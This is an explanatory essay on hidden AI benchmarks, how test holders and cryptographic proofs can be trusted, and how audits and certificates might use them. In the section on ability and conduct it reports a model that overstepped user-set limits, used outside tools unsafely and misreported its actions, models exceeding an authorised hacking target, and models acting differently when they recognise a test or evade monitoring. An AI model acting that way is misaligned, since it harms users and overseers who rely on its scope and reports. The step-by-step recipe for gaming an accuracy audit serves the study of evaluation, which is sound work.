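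But Cognition also decides what counts as good code, and it could tune its own products to the hidden tasks. There is no evidence that it has done so, but a small bias would be enough to matter, because Claude Opus 5.5 leads the next three models by four percentage points, or about five tasks. Bias is also harder to spot because the scoring includes judgements of style and of how well a change fits the project's conventions. A rule that required one maintainer's habits would have the same kind of flaw as the get_annotation test, but outsiders can't read the rules for the private tasks. Epoch AI's page on an earlier version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, is labelled "Not enough info".

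Artificial Analysis runs version 2.0 three times per task in its own harness, so readers don't have to trust Cognition to report the scores honestly. They still have to trust Cognition's choice of tasks and grading rules.

### Splitting, sealing and releasing a test

Giving the test to an organisation with no product in the field removes one conflict of interest, but FrontierMath shows that funding and contracts can create others. A certificate should therefore state who paid for the test, who owns it and who has seen the answers.

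Splitting the test among several custodians makes readers less dependent on any one of them. Suppose three organisations each write and keep 100 tasks to the same specification. If a model scores 70%, 71% and 88% on the three parts, the third may have leaked or be easier. Smaller problems would go unnoticed, because scores on two sets of 100 tasks can differ by about 13 points by chance. Giving all three organisations the whole test would let them check each other's tasks, but a leak from any one of them would expose the whole test. If each has a 5% chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 14%.

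A holder can also prove that it did not change a test after seeing the results. Before testing, it adds random characters to the file and publishes a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents. When it later releases the file, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare. Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives two requirements for a commitment. The fingerprint must reveal nothing about the contents (hiding), and it must be impossible for anyone to match it with different contents (binding).

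Sealing each task separately lets outsiders inspect some tasks while the rest stay hidden. If a holder seals 300 tasks and a public lottery picks 30 to open after the test, outsiders can examine those 30 and estimate the error rate in the rest. The lottery prevents the holder from choosing the best tasks to open. If 5% of the tasks are faulty, the sample has about an 80% chance of including at least one faulty task. At FrontierMath's error rate, 12 or 13 of the 30 would be faulty. The holder can't use the 30 opened tasks as hidden ones again.

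If the holder releases every task when it retires a test, outsiders can inspect the whole test, but a 12-month certificate could expire before they see the errors behind it. The holder also has to pay for replacement tasks, and developers get new practice material. Whoever owns the tasks may also refuse permission to release them, as OpenAI could for its FrontierMath problems.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

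A company could pass a test with one model and sell a cheaper one under the same name, and none of these arrangements would reveal it. Cryptography can prevent this even if the model stays secret. The company publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model reached a certain score on the test. The proof reveals nothing else about the model. The company can then give customers a similar proof with each answer, showing that the same model produced it.

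Luck and colleagues show that such a proof can be mathematically valid and still mislead, because it covers only the committed model on one particular set of questions. If the company sees those questions before it commits, it can build a model for them. Their example is an insurer that wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy audit:

1. The insurer obtains the audit cases and puts them in its training data with the correct decisions.
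2. Around each audit case, it adds many almost identical cases, all marked "deny".
3. It trains a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, in the normal way.
4. The tree decides every audit case correctly and denies nearly everything else.

A proof that the insurer followed the training procedure would not help, because the insurer did follow it. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. Adding extra copies of the audit cases to the training data also let the two datasets pass a standard statistical check for similarity.

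Six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable, some only if the auditor used public data. Most of the experiments used decision trees on small datasets, and the results for neural networks are only preliminary. But language models can fail in the same way. Small ones did when Schaeffer and colleagues trained them on copies of a mathematics test.

The remedy is to fix the order of events. The company first commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh questions at random, and only then does the company prove its score. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most t, draws n questions and passes any model with a measured error rate of at most t + δ. A model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ then passes with a probability of at most

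2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 questions and δ = 0.02, this is less than 0.1%. An auditor who wants an error rate of at most 15% would pass a model with up to 17% errors on the test, and could certify that its true error rate is at most 19%. With only 55 questions, the same confidence requires a δ of about 0.26, and the certified limit would be 53 points above the target, too high to be useful.

The auditor usually reveals the questions during the proof and so needs new ones for every audit. As alternatives, Luck and colleagues suggest more complex cryptography that keeps the questions hidden, or continuous checks on real users' queries. Neither would correct a bad answer key. The original FrontierMath had errors in 42% of its problems, and a flawless proof of a model's score on it would not have removed their effect on the score.

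### What readers can verify

| Arrangement | What a reader of the certificate can verify | What the reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| One third party | Its disclosed funding and methods, and any sample tasks | That the hidden tasks are correct, fair and still secret, and the scores accurate |
| Several custodians | Whether the scores on their parts agree | That they don't share a sponsor or the same mistakes |
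| Sealed commitment | That the tasks opened later are the ones sealed before the test | The quality of the unopened tasks, and the scoring |
| Delayed release | Every retired task and its answer | That the current tasks are as good, and that the retired ones stayed secret while in use |
| Cryptographic proof | That the committed model reached the score on those questions | That the questions are correct, and new to the company when it committed |

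Generating the tasks with a program almost removes the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny. For the spreadsheet certificate described at the start, the issuer could publish the generator for anyone to inspect. The company would commit to its model and harness before a public lottery supplied the random number from which the generator produces 10,000 tasks. Anyone could then check the tasks, which nobody could have known in advance. The certificate covers only spreadsheet formulas, so developers practising with the generator would not undermine it.

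Research mathematics has no generator that can produce new test problems automatically. Experts need many hours to write them, so testers have to reuse the same problems, and readers have to trust whoever holds them.

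## What a generalisation score says about deployment

Suppose a hidden test is free of errors, its holder is honest, and a model scores 90% on it. Before deciding to use the model, a company still needs evidence that the score reflects a real ability to do that family of tasks, that the ability extends to the company's own tasks, that the model will keep working reliably in the company's software, and that the harm from its remaining errors is acceptable. Strong evidence on one of these points doesn't make up for weak evidence on another. For example, a very precise score on grid puzzles is of little use to a company that can't tell whether skill at those puzzles is relevant to its work.

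### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can pass a test without using the ability the test was designed to measure. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) checked for this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple puzzles in the ARC format, each built around one concept, such as "inside and outside". The team asked three reasoning models to state the rule behind every answer. Given the puzzles as text and access to Python, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6%, slightly more than the 73% people solved. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% of people's.

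In one puzzle, the solver has to return the middle colour in a line. The models receive the colours as numbers. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This gives the right answer, 5, for the line 2, 5, 8, but it also gives 5 for the line 5, 2, 8, where the right answer is 2.

The comparison with people is rough. People saw coloured pictures, so they had no numbers to exploit, and the team could not classify the rules for about 19% of people's correct answers. The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The models' stated rules seem informative, because the models' answers matched them in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

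Unintended rules hardly matter for a claim about average performance on ConceptARC puzzles alone, but they do matter when the tasks change so that the intended and unintended rules give different answers, as they do when the line is reordered. A company's tasks will usually differ from the test's in many ways, and you can't tell from the score which differences will cause errors.

### From the test's tasks to the job's

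Benchmark makers often give buyers little help with this step. *Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 benchmark articles described earlier, found that only 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the articles compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. The review stops at 2024, so newer benchmarks may do better.

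*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two checks that social scientists use. Convergent validity means that scores on tests of the same ability rise and fall together. Discriminant validity means that the scores can be used to distinguish that ability from others. Mathematics tests would fail the second check if their scores correlated with spelling scores at least as strongly as with each other.

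A buyer who compares two models on a single coding test can miss a large difference between them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports nearly equal scores for GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the coding test DeepSWE (74.1% and 73.8%), but scores of 57.9% and 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test. Across the six models listed, the correlation between the two tests is about −0.3. Six models are too few for a reliable estimate, and their DeepSWE scores all lie within seven points of each other, so noise could be hiding a real relationship.

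Terminal-Bench scores correlate much more strongly with scores on the main set of FrontierCode 1.1, at about 0.9 across the same models. FrontierCode's stricter grading is closer to what a software company needs, because a maintainer would reject some changes that pass every automated test, such as those that ignore the project's conventions. The earlier comparison of open-weight models suggests that the two benchmarks may not agree for every model.

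Office work differs even more from puzzles. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in its better harness, but OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use that gives partial credit, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. Percentages on different tests don't share a scale, so these scores can't measure how Astra's skill at office work compares with its skill at games, but they do show that 99.9% is not a forecast of its success in an office. There is some sign that the two skills improved together, because Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 18.1% on AutomationBench. But Astra differs from Sol in many ways, and OpenAI says it trained Astra specifically for professional work, so skill at unfamiliar games may have little to do with the gain.

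Models with equal test scores can also perform differently when the inputs change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. The 50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Scores on the ordinary images barely predicted which copies would do best on the pixelated ones.

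They found the same problem in a system that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Ten versions of the system varied more in accuracy on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them gave equally reliable probabilities for the four camera types in the training data but differed markedly for the fifth. Versions of BERT, an early language model, were almost equally good at judging whether sentences had similar meanings, but differed widely in how much they relied on links between gender and occupation.

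D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. Many different models fit the training data and pass the ordinary test equally well, and which one the developer gets depends on chance. They studied older models trained for single tasks, whereas every customer of a commercial language model gets the same model. But developers replace their models often, and a new version with the same score may still fail on different inputs from the old one.

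### Getting it right every time

A model that can do a task may not do it every time. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles like those in ConceptARC. Each puzzle has three worked examples and ten test inputs that follow the same rule, compared with three test inputs in the original. The best of the eight open-weight models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the inputs right. It solved at least one input in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

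Those last two figures differ because the model got some inputs right and others wrong in 70% of the puzzles. They would be about equal if it had either inferred a puzzle's rule or missed it entirely. Faulty puzzles are unlikely to be the main reason for these mixed results, because the team reviewed every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

More examples of a task may help. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a very small network on the puzzles' worked examples. It solved all ten inputs in 2% of the puzzles when given three examples per puzzle, and in 58% when given 24. A company that can supply many examples of its own tasks might see a similar benefit, though training a small network is very different from giving examples to a large language model.

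The best commercial models, which the team did not test, may also be more consistent. ARC Prize reports that once leading models understand how an ARC-AGI-3 game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

In November 2026, Google released a benchmark meant to test whether a model solves easy tasks, and slight variations of them, every time. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary prompts, made of text and images, that cover 20 basic capabilities. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Solving every variation is a demanding standard, because a model that gets each version of a question right 98% of the time, independently of the others, has only an 82% chance of getting ten versions right in a row.

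Most everyday uses of a language model involve questions more like these than like research mathematics, so the exam fills a gap. Its scores for individual capabilities will be imprecise because each capability has an average of about 27 prompts. If a model scores 90% on one capability, the margin of error is roughly 11 points. LSDI's *Google lancia Humanity's First Exam, un test per l'affidabilità degli LLM* (2026) points out that Google made the test, so the published results are not an independent assessment of the industry.

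Google is asking the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, to keep the exam up to date. These questions are good for finding weaknesses, but they are not a random sample of what people ask. The more of them the exam contains, the more its scores will understate how reliable a model is in ordinary use.

### Successes and failures as evidence

A success proves that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test, but a model that fails may still be able to do the task with a different prompt, tool or harness, as the gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows. When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the ConceptARC puzzles as pictures and let it use Python, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. It therefore failed at least a tenth of the puzzles despite having worked out the rule.

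A safety tester checking whether a model could help a hacker needs to know the most it can do, so if the model fails a test, that is only weak reassurance. A company buying the model to rely on it needs to know how it usually performs, and a few impressive successes are little evidence of that.

The two groups may therefore need different scores for the same model. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The single-attempt score is more relevant to a company that will use the first answer it gets, while the four-attempt score is more relevant to the threat from a hacker who can keep trying. OpenAI also reports each model's best score across all effort levels, so a customer who plans to use a cheaper setting should expect a lower score.

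Retrying doesn't always help. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the same tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had a 55.9% chance of success, four attempts would have been enough for about 96% of the tasks. Sol must therefore have kept failing many of the same tasks. Those tasks may be beyond it, or a better harness might make the difference, as it did for Astra in the games.

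### Ability and conduct

A company that gives a model access to its systems also needs to know what the model will do without permission. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It could continue a task without asking the user, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe. Its explanations of what it had done were also less reliable. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

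NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the same model was less likely to give up when a task became hard. Persistence probably raises scores on most benchmarks. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, a player may use any of the controls and a wasted move only lowers the score, so trying everything carries little risk. In an office, an agent may find a locked folder or a missing approval, and the right response is often to stop and ask. Puzzle scores can't show whether a model will do that, because the puzzles never require it.

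A buyer can't infer a model's conduct from its ability scores, because conduct can improve or worsen as ability grows. OpenAI built a test in which a model faces a difficult or impossible hacking task and has an opportunity to go beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra, the more able model, in none. The test covers only one kind of situation, and OpenAI ran it itself. GPT-6.1 Astra was more able than GPT-6 Astra but worse at staying in scope.

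Tests of conduct can mislead because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. If a model exceeded its authority in 2% of real tasks but never in tests it recognised, and it recognised nine tests out of ten, testers would measure a rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this, since a model can recognise a test from its artificial setting even if it has never seen the questions. Recognition could also distort ability scores, for example if a model did badly on purpose to avoid restrictions.

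Testers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises the test, but they can't count on finding them. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. It is safer to make the test resemble the job as closely as possible, for instance by mixing prepared cases into real work.

### Choosing a model for invoices

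Suppose a firm receives 60,000 invoices a year and wants a model to read each one, match it to an order and propose a payment. Ten models are available, with scores from 55% to 93% on a hidden test of reading unfamiliar business documents. Three scored above 88%, and the firm runs trials of only these three instead of all ten. Because the documents were new to the models, the scores are also some evidence of how each model would handle a new supplier's layout. An ARC-AGI-3 score would help much less, since a model that learns games quickly may still misread a faded scan.

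The firm then tests the three models on 600 of its own invoices, drawn at random from last year's, for which it knows the right payments. The best model handles 97% correctly, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. At that rate, it would get about 1,800 invoices wrong in a year. If clerks catch these errors and each costs $10 to correct, the firm would spend $18,000 on corrections.

Fraud could cost far more. Suppose criminals posing as suppliers send the firm 20 invoices a year with a false bank account, and the firm loses $40,000 on each one it pays. If the model misses half of them, the firm loses $400,000 a year, over 20 times the cost of the ordinary errors. Yet these ten mistakes would lower the model's accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points. A random sample of 600 invoices also has an 82% chance of containing no fraud at all, so the firm learns almost nothing about this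 risk from the 97%.

The firm therefore has to prepare its own test cases. If it makes 300 varied invoices with false bank details and the model flags them all, the miss rate on invoices of this kind is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. The expected loss would be no more than about $8,000 a year if real criminals use similar tricks. They may not, because they can keep changing their methods until one works. Wu and colleagues also prove that testing can't in general rule out a rare weakness.

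D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that would also suit this trial: comparing groups of inputs, changing where the inputs come from, and changing one detail at a time. The table combines them with the other checks.

| Check | What the firm does | What it may find |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Runs 600 of last year's invoices | The everyday error rate |
| Comparison of groups | Separates the results by language, currency and supplier | A group with far more errors than the average |
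| New source | Adds phone photographs and layouts from new suppliers | Reliance on familiar formats |
| Matched pairs | Changes one detail, such as the currency or the logo, and runs the invoice again | A payment that stays the same when it should change, or changes when it should not |
| Prepared fraud | Mixes in 300 invoices with false bank details | Costly misses that a random sample would seldom include |
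| Missing approval | Withholds a permission that the task requires | A model that works around the obstacle and doesn't ask |

The harm these errors cause also depends on the rest of the firm's system. An ordinary program can compare every account number with the supplier's record and hold any invoice that doesn't match until a clerk has phoned the supplier. With this check, the firm might reasonably accept a model that misses some false invoices. The firm can also deny the model the power to release payments, so that the model can do less damage if it oversteps its instructions.

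After the trial, the hidden-test score adds little to what the firm knows about its current invoices. It remains useful for cases the trial could not include, such as invoices from future suppliers. The firm should still begin by running the model alongside its clerks and comparing their decisions, because new invoices may differ from old ones. It should also repeat the trial whenever the developer changes the model, even if the benchmark score stays the same.

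## Hidden tests as criteria for audits and certificates

The firm with the invoices can set its own pass mark because it bears the consequences of a wrong choice, but an auditor or certifying body decides on behalf of people who will never see the test. In a few fields, official bodies have for years relied on hidden test data to make such decisions.

### Faces, scans and exhaust pipes

NIST has long compared face-recognition programs on sequestered images, which it never releases. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs from sources such as visa applications and police records. It counts false matches, where a program takes two people for one, and false non-matches, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Government agencies consult the results when they buy such programs, but NIST does not certify them.

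A face recognition system is easier to test than a general-purpose model. Its task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person, and that task hardly changes from year to year. Targeted training doesn't undermine the test, because a developer who trains on millions of other faces gets better at exactly what the test measures. The test images never leave NIST's machines, so NIST can reuse them. General-purpose models do thousands of kinds of task, and companies seldom hand over their strongest models for testing.

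An overall error rate can hide a serious fault. In 2019, NIST reported that false matches in face recognition were often 10 to 100 times more common for some demographic groups than for others. A certificate based on average accuracy would not have shown this difference.

In July 2026, NIST extended the method to other kinds of AI. In its AI Technology Evaluation programme, outside organisations supply unpublished datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with their uncertainty (NIST, 2026). The programme started with results for one model on three tests, which cover quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks. In its *FAQs*, NIST tells readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and says that a score is not an endorsement.

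A company that sells medical software for reading scans may want to reuse the same patients' images to test each improved version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discourages this in its guidance on such software, first issued in 2012, but sets conditions for companies that do it anyway. They should keep results for individual cases from the development team, draw each test at random from a larger collection that grows over time, and limit how often they use any one case.

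The FDA also has an advantage over testers of general-purpose models because it clears a device for a stated use, such as finding possible tumours in mammograms. That use determines whose scans belong in the test, and doctors can often establish the right answer later from a biopsy. If the company changes the software in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it generally needs a new review, unless the FDA approved the planned change in advance. A general-purpose model has no single stated use, and its developer may change it every few weeks.

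Vehicle-emissions testing shows that results can become misleading when manufacturers know the test procedure. For years, European regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed sequence of speeds that lasted about 20 minutes. Manufacturers tuned their cars to this test, often legally. According to the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, real-world carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official figures by less than 10% for cars sold in 2001 and by about 40% by the mid-2010s.

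Volkswagen went further and broke the law, using software that detected the test from signals such as steering wheel position and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of its diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference by driving cars with on-board measuring equipment. From 2017, the European Union made road tests part of the approval of new models.

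An emissions test has no answers to memorise, and knowing its format was enough to cheat, so keeping individual items secret would not have prevented any of this. Regulators could fix the problem because anyone can buy a car and measure its emissions on the road. Those emissions, in grams per kilometre, are also what the law limits, whereas a benchmark score is usually a proxy for something else. Testers of AI models can still copy part of the remedy by buying access through an ordinary customer's account and checking whether the model performs as well there as it did in the official test.

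### What current AI rules ask for

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. An appendix to the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the EU and the United States. Roughly, internal validity means the result reflects what the evaluator set out to measure, and external validity means it also holds in real conditions. Contamination undermines internal validity, which gives developers a reason to use unseen tasks, but they still choose the test. Reproducibility is harder to achieve with a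 secret test because outsiders can't rerun it.

The network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk of contamination. It warns that training on a benchmark's format, as well as its contents, can raise scores. It also advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible, which is difficult if someone else holds them. The guide doesn't cover tests of agents or how to interpret results, so it gives auditors no pass mark.

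The US government's guidance is at an earlier stage. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. CAISI describes the draft as voluntary and acknowledges that benchmarks can't meet every objective (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, 2026). According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), the draft asks evaluators to choose benchmarks that fit their purpose, report uncertainty and keep their claims within the benchmark's scope. The draft also identifies internet access as a risk. A second draft, NIST AI 200-2, moves further from a common test. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a method for organisations to build their own evaluations.

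CAISI uses hidden tests in its own evaluations. To evaluate the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks, two of which were held out. These were the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, a test written by CAISI in which a model translates command-line programs into another programming language. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models that were about two months old, whereas CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

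The scores are only weak evidence that the hidden test detected a model's earlier training on the public tests.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek's model scored 30 points lower on PortBench than on the public test, but GPT-5.4 mini, almost equal to it on the public test, dropped by 32 points. PortBench is probably just better at separating strong coding models from weaker ones. DeepSeek's model also fell well behind on a cybersecurity test that CAISI built from a university's existing collection of challenges. A more important safeguard may have been that CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, while DeepSeek chose which ones to report.

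In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the requirement covers frontier model developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. It takes effect on 1 January 2028, and the penalty for a first violation of the law, SB 315, is up to $1 million.

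According to Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, the auditor under Illinois SB 315 checks whether the developer complied with its own safety framework. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes these as audits of AI models, which could mislead a reader. The framework has to address evaluations by third parties, but the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions no benchmark or pass mark. A developer that never promised to run a hidden test presumably can't fail the audit for not running one. If the developer did promise one in its framework, the auditor can check that the test took place, that the developer's staff could not see the tasks and that the published score is the real one. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) fairly calls the law a shift to independent verification, but the auditor verifies what the company did, not how able the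 model is.

Two California bills from 2025 concern the auditors more than the tests. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies that certify AI models, and a certified developer would gain some protection against lawsuits. Each body would propose its own audit methods. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules on independence. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

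| Rule or practice | Does it name a benchmark? | Does it require unseen tasks? | Who chooses the method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No | Only indirectly, through internal validity | The developer |
| Draft NIST AI 800-2 | No | No, though it warns of contamination | The evaluator |
| CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine | Two of the nine were held out | CAISI |
| Illinois SB 315 | None in the summaries | None in the summaries | The developer, in its framework |
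| California SB 813, as introduced | No | No | The certifying body |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | No | No | The auditor |
| White House accord | None reported | None reported | Not reported |

An auditor who wants to use a hidden test therefore has to write the criterion.

### A pass rule for 95%

Suppose the criterion is at least 95% success, with 95% confidence. A model whose true success rate is below 95% should then have at most a 5% chance of passing. If the rule allows no failures, a model with a 95% success rate has a 0.95ⁿ chance of passing a test of n tasks. That chance is 5.1% with 58 tasks and 4.8% with 59, so the test needs 59 tasks.

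A rule can also allow some failures if the test is longer. With up to c failures, n has to satisfy

Σ C(n, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to c, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tasks the model fails. All four rules in the table meet the criterion, but they treat good models very differently.

| Tasks | Failures allowed | Lowest passing score | Chance that a 98% model passes | Chance that a 99% model passes |
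|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 100% | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 98.9% | 44% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 98.4% | 55% | 87% |
| 311 | 9 | 97.1% | 90% | Over 99% |

A model that succeeds 98% of the time is well above the standard but would fail the 59-task test about 70% of the time, because its chance of passing all 59 tasks is 0.98⁵⁹, or about 0.30. The short test protects buyers from weak models but rejects most good ones. The 311-task test is the better choice for anyone who can run it.

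The tester has to choose one rule before starting. Beginning with 59 tasks, extending to 93 after one failure, and then to 124, gives the model extra chances to pass. A model with a true success rate of 95% would then pass about 9% of the time. Ten attempts at the 59-task test, with new tasks each time, would give the same model a 39% chance of passing at least once, whether it used one issuer or ten. An issuer who wants to allow three attempts can divide the 5% error allowance between them, which raises the no-failure test from 59 tasks to 80.

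All these figures assume independent tasks, so related tasks provide less evidence. They also treat every failure alike, though some may do much more harm than others. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points to aviation, where systems must meet reliability targets that depend on how serious a failure would be. An issuer could likewise set two criteria, such as at least 95% correct overall and no payment to the wrong account in 300 prepared cases.

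The Princeton researchers also recommend running each task several times, and use five runs themselves, because two models with the same accuracy can behave differently. One may always fail the same tasks, which a buyer can learn to give to a person, while the other fails different tasks each time. In their study of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. Repeated runs are worth doing for a model that will work without supervision. But they can't replace new tasks in the pass rule, because five runs of one task are not equivalent to five independent tasks.

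### A specimen certificate

This invented certificate is for a model that reads invoices. It uses the 311-task rule.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer | A named testing laboratory. The developer pays the same fee whether it passes or fails |
| System | Model X, version 3.2, medium reasoning effort |
| Harness | The laboratory's own, version 1.4. One attempt per invoice, no web access, no power to make payments |
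| Criterion | At least 95% of invoices read without any error, with 95% confidence |
| Task family | Reading the supplier, amount, currency and due date from invoices in English |
| Sampling | 311 suppliers, drawn at random from a sealed pool of 5,000 after the developer had committed to the version, with one invoice from each |
| Number of families | One |
| Developer's exposure | Knew the format and 50 sample invoices for eight months. States that it trained on generated invoices. Had no access to the pool. First attempt |
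| Result | 304 of 311 correct (97.7%), with a 95% interval from 95.4% to 99.1% |
| Exclusions | Handwriting, other languages, fraudulent invoices, and whether the model stays within its permissions |
| Expiry | 12 months after the test |
| Retest triggers | Any change to the model, effort setting or harness. A leak from the pool. Three errors in the answer key. Customers' records that show an error rate above 5% |

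The laboratory took only one invoice from each supplier to keep the results independent, so the 97.7% gives every supplier equal weight, however many invoices it sends. A firm that gets half its invoices from three suppliers should test those three itself.

The entry on exposure doesn't count against the model here, but it would be a serious weakness on a certificate for "handling unfamiliar documents".

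Errors in the answer key are a trigger because they can change whether the model passes. The model failed seven invoices, and the pass rule allows nine. If the laboratory later found that three of the answers it had marked correct were wrong, the model would have ten failures and would no longer pass. Customers' records matter because they are the certificate's equivalent of a road test. The Princeton researchers credit aviation's incident-reporting system with large gains in safety, and a certificate could require customers to report errors in a similar way.

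### Useful certificate or false assurance

Such certificates would be useful because most buyers can't test models themselves. A firm with 2,000 invoices a year will not hire testers, build a sealed pool and compare ten models, but one laboratory can do this once for thousands of such firms. Without certificates, these firms would have to rely on figures that developers select, and DeepSeek's selection made its model look about six months more advanced than CAISI's did. Certificates would also give the auditors in Illinois something more concrete to check. If a developer's framework required a certificate before release, an auditor could verify that it existed, covered the right version and had not expired.

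The main objection is that certificates create false assurance, and may leave buyers worse off than if they had no certificate and stayed careful. People will remember that Model X is certified and forget that the certificate excludes fraud. The specimen states its exclusions honestly, but a sales page will probably leave most of them out. An issuer can limit this by controlling the wording, so that a developer may advertise "certified for reading English invoices" but not "certified AI", and by withdrawing certificates from companies that break the rule. These measures work for claims the issuer can see, but not for what a salesperson tells a customer.

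Confidence levels can mislead even careful readers. Suppose 100 models apply for the certificate, of which 80 have a true success rate of 94%, just below the standard, and 20 have a rate of 98%. Under the 59-task rule, about two of the weak models and six of the good ones will pass. A quarter of the certified models then fall below the standard, although the issuer applied its 95% confidence rule correctly. Under the 311-task rule, about 18 good models and fewer than one weak model pass, so only about 4% of the certificates are wrong. This part of the objection therefore applies to short tests, and an issuer can answer it by paying for longer ones.

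A pass mark gives developers a reason to aim at the test, and this objection is harder to answer. The emissions gap grew while regulators approved every car. Drawing new tasks after the developer has committed to a version defeats the attack by Luck and colleagues, who built a model around known audit cases. But it does not stop a developer from neglecting whatever the certificate leaves out, such as handwriting, and putting all its effort into what the laboratory counts. The best protection is to compare test results with customers' records and change the test when the two diverge. European regulators let the emissions gap grow for well over a decade before they added road tests.

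Some failures are also too rare or too harmful for a success rate to describe, and Wu and colleagues show that testing outputs can't in general rule them out. A laboratory can exclude such failures from a certificate, as the specimen does, but if they are the main reason people want one, the exclusion removes most of its value. A certificate that an agent runs a chemical plant with 95% success would be worse than none. In such cases the issuer should refuse to issue one, and the operator should rely on limits on what the model can do.

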